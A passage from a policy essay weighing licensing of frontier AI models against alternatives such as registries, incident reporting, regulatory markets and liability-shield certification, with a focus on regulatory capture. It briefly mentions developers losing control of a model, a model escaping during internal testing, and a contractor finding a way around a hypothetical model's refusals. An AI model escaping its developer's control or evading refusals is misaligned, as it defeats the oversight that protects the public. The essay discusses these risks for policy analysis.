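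The gap matters less if the main danger is that a developer will lose control of its own model. Frontier companies would probably face that danger first, and a license could govern their conduct regardless of what others published months later.

### Whether foreign competition defeats domestic rules

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, makes a broader case against prerelease approval. Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the Department of Energy, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI. He thinks three features of AI development make it much harder to control who builds more capable models:

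- Inspectors can look for uranium and enrichment plants, but AI development leaves no comparable trace.
- AI brings military and economic power, so countries have strong reasons to break any agreement that limits it. Democracies would comply openly, while nobody could check whether authoritarian states were complying.
- Restraint would cost the public better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and other benefits, so no government could sustain it for long.

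Koonin overstates how hard detection is. He writes that a bedroom can be a laboratory, but while someone could run a downloaded model there, they couldn't train one like Larch on 100,000 chips. He also claims that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same as forecasting the weather. The power-meter experiment casts doubt on this, since it detected training even when an operator tried to disguise it.

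Koonin is also skeptical that the government could supervise AI developers as it supervises banks. A bank cannot easily escape supervision because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked its supervisors could relocate, spread out its operations or publish its models. Relocating would probably be harder than he suggests. The Commerce Department has already used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models, and it might use them to stop a company from taking its models abroad. A deployment license would also make it illegal to publish a model without approval, but the government could not undo the release if a company broke the law.

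His argument is much stronger for developers that were never in the United States. No domestic license can bind them, and he warns that slowing Western companies alone would be "strategic abdication." He would require American developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to examine, rather than require them to get approval for releases.

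In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) agree that the United States cannot stop capable models from spreading abroad, but they think it can regulate its own companies without losing to China. They argue that export controls push foreign customers toward Chinese open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, the Chinese open-weight share of traffic rose from less than 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026.

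Graylin and Rosenwasser see domestic rules as different because China already has them. A company there must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration before offering a public AI service. Companies had completed this process for more than 700 large models by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long argued that American companies could not slow down because China would not. But in June 2026 he endorsed mandatory testing before release and government power to block unsafe models.

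China's experience is good evidence that an AI industry can move fast when models are reviewed before release, but much weaker evidence that such reviews make models safe. The reviews also enforce political controls on content, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 while the rules were in force. The Chinese government would have to block the release of a dangerous Chinese open-weight model to keep it off the internet, and it could build on its existing reviews to do so. Koonin expects countries to honor commitments to block releases only while doing so requires little sacrifice. He has more hope for narrow agreements where the harm is severe and countries would give up little by complying, such as one against using AI to design biological weapons.

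## Regulatory capture and market concentration

Even a license that officials could enforce perfectly might end up serving the companies that hold it. Critics often call this regulatory capture, meaning that companies steer a regulator toward their own interests. The charge runs together three claims:

- The leading companies lobby for licenses in order to keep rivals out.
- A regulator that relies on those companies for expertise comes to favor them.
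- Compliance costs so much that smaller developers give up, even if nobody intended it.

Unlike the claim about lobbying, which depends on what companies want, the claim about costs could be true even if every executive and official acted in good faith.

### Licenses as a way to keep rivals out

The theory behind the claim about lobbying comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." If a politically powerful industry got cash from the government, new companies would enter to claim a share. Limiting entry keeps the benefit for existing companies, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. According to ProMarket's (2021) account of the theory, companies usually win contests over regulation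 because a small group of producers can organize to lobby and finance campaigns, while consumers are unorganized and poorly informed.

Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938, and that federal control over deposit insurance had cut the rate at which new commercial banks opened by 60 percent. He also noted that truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

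These examples apply only partly to AI. Airlines and truckers needed certificates of "convenience and necessity," so an agency could turn down a safe applicant because existing companies already met the demand. Anderljung and colleagues, like *Certified Safe*, propose licenses that depend on safety standards, so any number of developers could qualify.

*Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, draws a different lesson from the agency's three million radio licenses. Broadcast licenses originally came with expectations about competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Licensees grew rich, used their wealth to gain political power, and got those expectations weakened or removed. The essay acknowledges that radio frequencies are scarce and AI models are not, so a model license would not create the same kind of monopoly.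 But a licensed AI company would have the same reason to seek looser conditions.

Stigler's account of the railroads may be the closest parallel. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains. Open-weight models are a cheap substitute for closed ones, much as trucks were for trains, so a rule against releasing weights would help the companies that sell closed models. This benefit would not prove that the companies had captured the regulator, because the rule would also have a safety reason, which is that nobody can recall a published model.

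A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later concluded that Stigler's famous sentence was too strong. His own article includes exceptions. When the government handed out oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent, because small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. He also thought that some industries had little to gain from regulation because nobody could control the substitutes for their products. Likewise, a license protects American AI companies less if foreign open-weight models remain freely available.

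Research on AI companies gives the lobbying claim only weak support. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in early 2024, with policy experts who were not then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Most feared that companies would weaken or prevent regulation. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition, and two of those were doubtful. One said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry did not apply to "billion-dollar training runs." Another interviewee suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors would have to spend as much. These informed impressions from a small sample cannot settle what companies intend.

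Wei and colleagues define capture more strictly than many critics do, as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2023 that the lobbying for licenses could itself count as capture. Under the stricter definition, the lobbying would not count unless it led to a harmful policy.

### What the companies asked for in 2023 and 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licensing in May 2023. That September, Anthropic published a safety policy and compared it to the testing of cars and aircraft before sale. Guha and colleagues, who note this comparison, thought the policy's commitments could easily translate into a licensing regime.

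OpenAI was less enthusiastic once the government began to control its releases. When it held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it said it did not want this kind of government vetting to become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press).

By December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were again asking for limits, and all three did so on the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarizes the proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company used a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders thought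 developers should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture.

These proposals resemble licensing, but not all of them are licensing. A government that can block a release might still let companies go ahead without asking permission first. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the recent statements of five large developers in November and found a variety of proposals "without clear rules."

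OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, wanted rules that would not slow it down in 2025, and objected to government vetting in June 2026. If a license reliably protected the leading companies, OpenAI should have supported it steadily, so this record suggests that controls burden leading companies too. A critic could reply that OpenAI wanted a law it could help write and disliked only an informal process it could not control, and its public statements fit that explanation equally well.

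The details of a proposal are better evidence of motive. A company trying to exclude rivals should favor rules that burden them more than itself. Amodei's pause could instead burden the leaders more, because the companies with the best models have the most to gain from using them in research. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so a 90-day pause that bound only the leaders could use up nearly all of their lead. If the pause bound everyone, it would tend to keep them ahead.

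People who allege capture often have interests of their own. Sacks is an investor, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture suit their business. Lobbying expenditure does not establish whether capture is occurring either. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying, OpenAI $1 million and Meta $7.1 million, as Axios reported in *AI+ Government*. These totals show that the companies can afford influence, but not whether they lobbied for stricter rules or weaker ones.

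### Regulators that depend on the companies

A regulator can come to favor the companies it oversees without being bribed. Larch's developer would tell the agency how its models improve with computation, which tests were informative and how wide a prediction range was reasonable. After months of working with the developer's engineers, an inspector might start to share their assumptions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture "need not be a corrupt" process. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely, and frontier AI meets all of them: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands.

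In 15 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy. They named direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, because the companies produce the relevant statistics and officials struggle to dispute them. Developers would have the same advantage under the procedure in *Certified Safe*, because they make the predictions, draft the test plan and run most of the tests.

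Dependence of this kind would probably make licenses too easy for established companies to get, rather than too hard for others. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, identified 27 ways companies can capture regulation and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common accompanying arguments, that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape and harms the national interest, all favor weaker rules. The study describes how capture works but does not try to measure how much of it there is.

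Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture a regulator. They examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Business comments contained less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies controlled what regulators know, their comments should have contained the most technical evidence.

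That result is reassuring about how an agency would write general criteria, because anyone can comment on a proposed rule, but much less so about individual licenses. The evidence on Larch would come mainly from its developer's private tests, and no university could submit competing results without access to the model.

Groups other than AI developers might also influence a licensing agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI threatens the interests of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, among others. These groups might want the government to restrict a competitor. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health care occupations. A licensing agency could therefore be too lenient toward developers on safety and too strict about uses of AI that compete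 with an organized profession.

### What compliance costs do to smaller developers

A good rule can still drive small companies out of a market. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to close or sell.

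Guha and colleagues show how expensive approval can become by citing a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, based on 63 of the 355 new products the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. They also cite a study of new high-risk medical devices, which found that only established companies offered meaningful competition.

The drug figure is a poor guide to what an AI license would cost. It covers a company's whole investment in research and development, including finding the drug, and does not separate out the part that regulation adds. A responsible company would test its drugs even without the FDA. Clinical trials also must follow patients for months or years, while most tests of a model need only skilled testers and computers.

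To see when the cost of a license would matter, suppose compliance costs $50 million for any model, a figure invented for illustration.

| Training run | Chip cost at Larch's price | Compliance as a share of chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | 360% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | 36% |
| Larch (3 x 10^26 FLOP) | $418 million | 12% |
| A billion-dollar run | $1 billion | 5% |

The expert who dismissed barriers to entry was therefore right about the largest training runs. A license would matter more to a company just above the usual threshold of 10^26 FLOP, where a new competitor would probably start. If lawmakers lowered the threshold to 10^25 to keep up with better algorithms, compliance would cost several times as much as the chips, and many developers would probably give up.

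Delay also favors established companies, which keep earning money from their other models while they wait for a decision. A new company earns nothing from its only model until the agency approves it. Large companies can also use the same lawyers and safety staff for several applications.

Critics also draw on research on occupational licensing, which has produced mixed results. Guha and colleagues cite studies in which the quality of service improved after states began licensing previously unregulated health care occupations. Other studies suggest that quality improves less with each further tightening of the requirements. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduces employment in the licensed occupations and lowers the wages of unlicensed workers relative to licensed workers with similar education and experience.

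The findings on wages and employment have little bearing on frontier AI, because a license would apply to perhaps five to ten American companies rather than to millions of workers. They would matter more if governments licensed individual machine-learning engineers, as some organizations have proposed. Guha and colleagues warn that licensing in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing, combined with racist admission policies at unions and professional schools, sharply reduced the number of Black practitioners. The findings on quality are more useful, since they suggest that licensing can help when customers cannot judge safety themselves, and that an agency should be wary of adding requirements with no demonstrated benefit.

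### How concentration could make AI less safe

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that a more concentrated market would itself be dangerous. When thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in the model can exploit all of them. They thought this was already true of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2023.

Their other main example is hiring. Suppose a candidate applies to ten companies, and each uses a screening tool that rejects half of all applicants. If the tools decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the candidate is about one in 1,000. If all ten companies use the same tool and it gives the candidate the same result each time, the chance is one in two. The average rejection rate is the same in both cases, but the shared tool shuts some people out of all ten companies. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a few developers would have great power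 over what people can say through AI and the opinions that chatbots spread.

How much licensing would contribute to this depends on how many developers it drove out of the market. The GPT-3.5 example shows that a market can become concentrated without licensing. Employers can also instruct or fine-tune the same model differently, which would make their decisions less alike. And the developer of a shared model can fix a security flaw for every customer at once, while users of an open-weight model have to update their own copies.

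Supporters of licensing mostly worry about other dangers, such as someone stealing a dangerous model or a company losing control of one. Fewer frontier developers would mean fewer places where either could happen. A license might therefore reduce the risk of a rare catastrophe while making ordinary failures more widespread. It could also make flaws harder to find, because openness has helped outsiders discover and fix security problems, as Guha and colleagues point out. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strongest against a license that covers many ordinary models, because such a license would reduce variety without preventing many catastrophes.

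### Whether a rule can be both unenforceable and stifling

Kapoor and Narayanan say both that governments could not enforce licenses and that licenses would harm competition. A participant in a 2023 online discussion found it hard to see how both could be true, because a rule that developers can ignore should not stifle them. The participant allowed for one exception, a rule that hampers developers but not enough to make anyone safer.

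That exception may be quite common, because a rule can burden people who obey the law without stopping those who don't. Under radio licensing, licensed broadcasters enjoyed what the Brookings essay calls "quasi-monopolies," while unlicensed stations kept appearing. The commission shut down one that was just a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Such stations were too small to threaten the licensed broadcasters' business, but they could still interfere with signals.

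Licensing could also protect licensed companies from competition even if it is enforced too weakly to protect the public. Large banks and hospitals will not knowingly buy an illegal model, so an American startup that cannot get a license loses its best customers even if the agency has few inspectors. But the lack of a license will not deter a criminal from downloading a foreign open-weight model.

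Critics can go only so far in arguing both that licensing would protect licensed companies from competition and that it would be unenforceable. If many customers switched to unlicensed models, the licensed companies would gain little protection. The government probably could detect most training runs above 10^26 FLOP inside the United States, so critics could argue that licensing those models would be costly to developers, but not that it would be unenforceable. They can make both complaints more easily about a low threshold, which covers many small companies and is much harder to police.

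### Safeguards against capture

Supporters of licensing can adopt protections from other regulated industries. A cooling-off period would bar officials from working for a company they had supervised for perhaps two years after they left the agency. One of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. But a long ban would discourage talented people from joining an agency that already pays far less than the developers, unless the government paid them more.

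Rotating inspectors among companies would keep them from growing too close to any one developer, but with so few companies at the frontier, an inspector would soon return to the same people. Rotation could also remove an inspector who knows a project just when that knowledge is needed. If Larch's inspector moved on at day 43, for example, a newcomer would have to make sense of the overshoot. Rotating inspectors only after a project ends would avoid this.

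Independent expertise most directly addresses the agency's dependence on developers. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical knowledge in government and civil society, funding AI research independently and giving civil society groups more access to policymaking. The agency might let a university team repeat Larch's hacking tests and publish any disagreement with the developer. The team would need its own money and computers, because many academics rely on AI companies for both.

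Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organizations, which would reduce their compliance costs. If the government paid 80 percent of the $50 million bill, a developer's compliance costs for a 10^26 FLOP training run would fall from 36 percent of its chip costs to about 7 percent. The subsidy would not shorten the wait for a licensing decision. The agency could review new companies' applications first, but established companies would then wait longer.

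A statute could also guard against the kind of exclusion Stigler described by forbidding the agency to consider whether the market needs another developer. It could require written reasons for each refusal, so that a rejected company could show that a rival had received a license on weaker evidence.

The simplest protection for small developers is a high threshold, because those below it pay nothing. But it gives less protection to a company about to challenge the leaders. A developer whose training compute grew from 0.9 x 10^26 to 1.1 x 10^26 FLOP would owe the full $50 million, and might choose to stay below the threshold. Lawmakers could phase in the requirements as companies grow, as the FRONTIER Act does with its revenue and spending tiers. Raising the threshold further would spare more challengers, but it would also leave more small, dangerous models without review.

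## The alternatives that critics propose

Subsidies and high thresholds would make a license easier for small developers to bear, but many critics prefer other policies. Some want the government to collect information before it decides anything else. Others want private organizations to check the models, or want standards that apply to both large and small developers. Still others would focus on making hospitals, power grids and laboratories harder to attack.

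| Proposal | What the developer must do | Who checks | Who can stop a release | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Describe the model to the government | A registry office | Nobody in the 2023 version; the government in the 2026 version | Officials know who built the model |
| Incident reporting | Report harm and near misses | An agency that collects the reports | Nobody | The reports inform later rules |
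| Standards without a license | Keep its products' effects within set limits | A new federal agency | Unsettled | The agency enforces the standards |
| Regulatory markets | Buy oversight from a private regulator | The private regulator, which the government supervises | The private regulator, if its rules allow | The government can close the regulator |
| Private certification | Nothing, unless it opts in | A private body, every year | Nobody | Victims of misuse usually cannot sue a certified developer |
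| Resilience | Be open about high-stakes systems and report incidents | Many different bodies | Nobody | Defenders limit the damage |
| Licensing | Apply and supply evidence | A licensing agency | The agency, by withholding approval | The agency can suspend the license |

Some people who propose alternatives do not reject licensing. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the white paper with Anderljung and colleagues, also helped design two of the alternatives, registration and regulatory markets.

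### Collecting information first

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed requiring developers to register any model slightly more capable than GPT-4. Developers would confidentially tell the government the model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, without handing over the model. Deploying an unregistered model or using its services would be illegal. A bank that wanted to use a new model would therefore ask its supplier for proof of registration, so customers would do much of the enforcement.

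Hadfield (2026) restates the proposal in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* and explains that the threshold marks the point beyond which the government does not know what developers are building, which may not be where models become dangerous. Developers would report the safety tests they had run and the risks they knew about, but would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, set out a fuller version in *AI Model Registries* (2024).

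Registration avoids several objections to licensing. Officials would not have to certify that a model was safe, so they could start before reliable safety tests existed. Developers would not have to wait for a decision. The registry's staff would see filings from every leading developer and could learn enough to advise Congress on stricter rules. Hadfield and her co-authors (2023) describe registration as a foundation for licensing, if policymakers later want it.

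The filings might be incomplete or false, however. Guha and colleagues cite the federal database in which sponsors of clinical trials must report their results. Almost 55 percent of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone, even though a late report can cost a sponsor thousands of dollars a day. But Guha and colleagues also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register.

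In 2023, Hadfield and her co-authors proposed de-registration as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive filings. Supporters of licensing can object that this penalty would not keep a dangerous model off the market if its developer described it honestly. Hadfield's 2026 version answers this objection with what she calls an "off-switch." If officials discovered a serious enough risk, they could suspend the model's registration, and its commercial customers would have to stop using it. The customers' software might check the model's status every time it sent a question.

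The switch might not work on open-weight models. Hadfield leaves open whether a company should have to check a model's registration before running a downloaded copy for internal use. She notes that open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell below the proposed threshold. The best of them now trail the frontier by only months, so exempting internal use would leave out some of the world's most capable models.

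Guha and colleagues put more weight on adverse event reporting, in which an agency collects reports of harm and looks for patterns. Medical device makers must already report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and agencies for aviation, workplace safety and consumer products run similar systems. Guha and colleagues want both mandatory and voluntary reports for AI. They expect such a system to need limited technical expertise and to reveal dangers as they emerge, including ones nobody thought to test for.

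Reporting and registration would support each other. If five hospitals each reported that an AI model had recommended a dangerous dose, officials would need to know whether all five had used the same model and who had built it. They could then have the fault repaired, perhaps years before a licensing agency would have thought to test for it. But reporting works only after harm has occurred or somebody has noticed a near miss. It therefore suits frequent, limited harms better than rare catastrophes, which might happen before anyone had reported a warning sign.

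### Standards for every developer

Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator who drew lessons from broadcast licenses, considers Altman's 2023 plan "two-thirds of the right idea." In his Brookings essay, he keeps the standards and the new agency but drops the license. A license for the largest models would not stop people from using small ones for fraud or fake videos. Wheeler wants standards for the effects of all AI. Industry, government and civil society would draft them together, and the agency would approve and enforce them.

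His favorite precedent is Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy that giggled when touched. Elmo emitted a weak radio signal, so it had to meet federal criteria meant to prevent interference. The criteria limited the toy's effect on other devices and left its design to the manufacturer. Similarly, building codes can require a building to withstand an earthquake without dictating how to drive a nail.

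The precedent also shows where the proposal is weakest. An engineer can measure a toy's radio signal in a laboratory, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure how much a frontier model would help a terrorist. Without such a measurement, the agency could enforce its standard only after an attack. Wheeler gives the agency "teeth" but does not make clear whether it could keep a product off the market. If AI models needed a federal seal before sale, as Elmo did, his plan would amount to approval regulation and would cover far more developers than most licensing proposals do.

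Wheeler also argues that freely available models leave a huge gap in licensing. They would leave one in his standards too, because an agency has little leverage over an anonymous user of a model that a foreign company gave away. His approach has one advantage here, because a rule against a harmful effect applies to the person who causes it. Prosecutors could therefore pursue a user they identified, even if they couldn't reach the developer.

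### Private regulators that compete for customers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, begin with the government's shortage of expertise. They doubt that hiring more engineers would solve it, because public agencies are not good at inventing new technology. They would rather create an industry that profits from inventing ways to oversee AI.

Under one proposal, the government would decide what outcome it wanted and license several private regulators that could achieve it. Every developer covered by the law would have to hire one of them, but could switch to another. The private regulators would write the technical rules, inspect their customers and penalize violations. They would compete on cost and convenience but not on safety, because the government would close any regulator whose customers failed to achieve the required outcome.

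Hadfield and Clark explain how this might work for biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license a testing company only if its methods gave high confidence that terrorists could not use the models to get better at making certain toxins. At first the experts would have to judge what counted as high confidence. They would reassess the testing companies often and make the requirement more specific as the science improved.

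A testing company that wants customers has a reason to go easy on them. Hadfield and Clark themselves give two examples of this danger. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were immune from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the agency's oversight was inadequate.

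Hadfield replies that a private regulator loses all its market share if it loses its license, which limits how lenient it can be. Its competitors also have a reason to expose its leniency. And officials may find it easier to watch five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies.

That last advantage disappears at the frontier, where Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a field with two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. Even nine developers might be too few. If three private regulators divided them equally, a regulator would lose a third of its customers when one developer left, so it would find it hard to refuse a developer's requests. Guha and colleagues suggest pooled payment to keep auditors independent. Developers could pay into a common fund, which could assign the auditors.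 This would make leniency less profitable, but developers could no longer choose their regulator, so the competition that was supposed to produce better methods would weaken too.

Outcomes are also harder to measure for frontier AI than for other industries. A government can compare regulators of self-driving cars by counting accidents among their customers, but it cannot wait for biological attacks to happen before judging regulators of frontier AI. Experts would have to judge a testing company's methods with the same immature science that makes it hard to license a model directly. The market might improve that science faster than a government agency would, but until it did, the government would have no dependable way to tell a strict regulator from a lenient one.

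### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball adapts the idea and makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies with technical and legal expertise. To be certified by one of these bodies, a developer would have to meet the body's published safety and security standards and pass an audit every year. In exchange, nobody could sue the developer under tort law for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

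Ball offers this protection because he thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse. A person who loses money to telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and Ball expects AI to become as basic to the economy as the telephone. Victims also tend to sue the party with the most money, which may not be the one most at fault. By his account, only about half the money from tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program that compensates people for vaccine injuries. He worries most that a judge and jury without expertise would set the first real safety standard for AI while deciding a single unusual case.

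A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by a model that escaped during internal testing. It also would not affect civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball would also accept a narrower version, in which full protection applied only to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage.

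Ball proposes an unusual safeguard against lenient certifiers. If the commission withdrew a private certifier's license, every developer it had certified would immediately lose protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a certifier known for approving careless ones. But the commission might be reluctant to use this power, because if one certifier had approved half of the leading developers, punishing it for overlooking one company's misconduct would expose all of them to lawsuits. Ball calls the device blunt and intends it only for serious misconduct.

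Supporters of licensing also object that protection from lawsuits is worth most to a company with a lot to lose, so a reckless startup with few assets might not opt in. The threat of a lawsuit would then be the only restraint on the startup, and a weak one, because a court cannot collect money the company does not have. Supporters add that even full compensation would not bring back people who died in an epidemic.

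### Preparing for dangerous models to spread

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor class licensing as "nonproliferation," along with export controls and bans on open-weight models, because it limits who can obtain powerful AI. They would instead aim for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm no matter who has the models.

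Some critics argue that nonproliferation leaves society exposed when it fails, because one theft or one cheaper training method can defeat a policy that relies on keeping a model away from criminals. Defenses at the point of attack would still work after such a failure. For example, a company that makes synthetic DNA can screen its orders for dangerous sequences whether a customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. Guha and colleagues similarly suggest investigating laboratories that are outside the industry's gene synthesis consortium and may be willing to make dangerous influenza strains.

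Narayanan and Kapoor also object to licensing on principle. They think a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count forecasts of AI catastrophe among them. Supporters of licensing could answer that releasing a dangerous model imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Allowing the release also means acting on a disputed forecast.

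In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to Derek Thompson's argument that AI's dangers emerge in ways even its developers do not foresee, and that this justifies government limits on what companies may release. They cite the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a superhuman scale. Software makers used the same tools to repair their products, with the advantage of better access to their own code. The transition was painful, and for a time teenagers could take down major websites, but governments did not have to restrict the tools.

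The example is encouraging for organizations that fix their software quickly, but many do not. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They want to extend AI-assisted security testing and rewards for reporting flaws to these organizations. That could take years, while a new model can make attackers more capable the day it is released.

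Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that governments have not invested enough in resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. The "radical optionality" that Winter and Bullock recommend would depend on similar investments. Supporters of licensing can agree that defenders need money and plans, and still want the few extra months that restrictions might provide.

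Resilience is least convincing as a response to a developer losing control of its own model. Better hospital security would limit some of the damage but would not help the developer regain control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their measures, including open model releases and more competition, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend those measures cautiously because they do not expect AI to develop that way, and they want governments to be ready to change course if it does.

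### A model found dangerous a week before launch

Rowan, a hypothetical model, is due for public release next Monday. Today a contractor finds a way around its refusals and concludes that Rowan could give an amateur substantial help toward making a biological weapon. The developer thinks a repair would take six weeks and cost $400 million in lost business. It estimates a 1 percent chance that releasing Rowan without the repair would lead to an attack causing $100 billion in damage.

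The expected damage is $1 billion, so the public would be better off if the developer waited. But suppose the company is worth $20 billion. Even if it had to pay everything it owned after an attack, its expected loss from a lawsuit would be only $200 million. That is half the cost of waiting, so if it considered only money, it would launch.

**Registration.** The developer has already registered Rowan and now has to correct its filing. Registration laws often allow a set period for updates, and if this one allows 30 days, the developer can launch before the correction is due. If the law requires immediate notice, officials learn of the danger before the launch. Under the 2023 proposal, they can warn other agencies and urge the developer to wait, but they have no grounds to remove Rowan from the registry if the filing is honest. Under the 2026 version, they can suspend Rowan's registration,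 which bars companies from buying access to it.

**Private certification.** If the developer never opted into certification, its main legal reason to wait is the threat of a lawsuit, which it has calculated is not enough. If it did opt in, its certifier can demand a repair and withdraw the certificate if the developer refuses, but it cannot stop the launch. A court might well consider it reckless to release Rowan after such a clear warning, in which case certification would not protect the developer. If the contractor's evidence were ambiguous, the developer might keep its protection and have even less to fear from a lawsuit than an uncertified company. *Regulatory Markets* would instead require the developer to have a private regulator, which could forbid the launch if its rules required approval. The developer could threaten to switch regulators, but it would have trouble doing so within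 a week.

**Licensing.** If the agency has not yet approved Rowan, officials can wait for better evidence while the model stays off the market. If they approved it last month, they have to suspend the license before Monday, and the developer may challenge the suspension. Once an agency has granted a license, it is therefore in much the same position as a registry that can order a model off the market.

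All of these procedures depend on someone reporting the contractor's discovery. A developer that hid the discovery could launch under any of them, including licensing, unless the agency's own testers had found the same weakness.

The comparison also changes if the contractor was wrong and experts find, after six weeks of further tests, that Rowan gives an amateur no more help than a search engine. The licensing agency would then have cost the developer $400 million and kept a useful model from its customers without any benefit, while the 2023 registry would have cost them almost nothing.

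### How an alternative can become a license

Guha and colleagues warn that the usual categories of regulation easily turn into one another. A rule requiring the government to review an audit before a model is released can work as a license. A disclosure duty can too, if few developers can afford to meet it.

Hadfield's off-switch also moves registration closer to licensing. A developer may begin without approval but must stop if officials object. If the registry could also refuse a filing until its staff were satisfied with the model's safety, developers would need permission from the start, even if the law still called the system registration. Letting officials reject only incomplete or false filings could keep registration distinct from licensing.

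In a regulatory market, the government licenses private regulators, and each developer must remain in good standing with one of them. If a private regulator's rules require its approval before release, the developer effectively needs a license, though not from the government. A developer refused by one regulator could still try another, which would protect it from a single regulator's prejudice or excessive caution but would also give the developer of a dangerous model several chances at approval.

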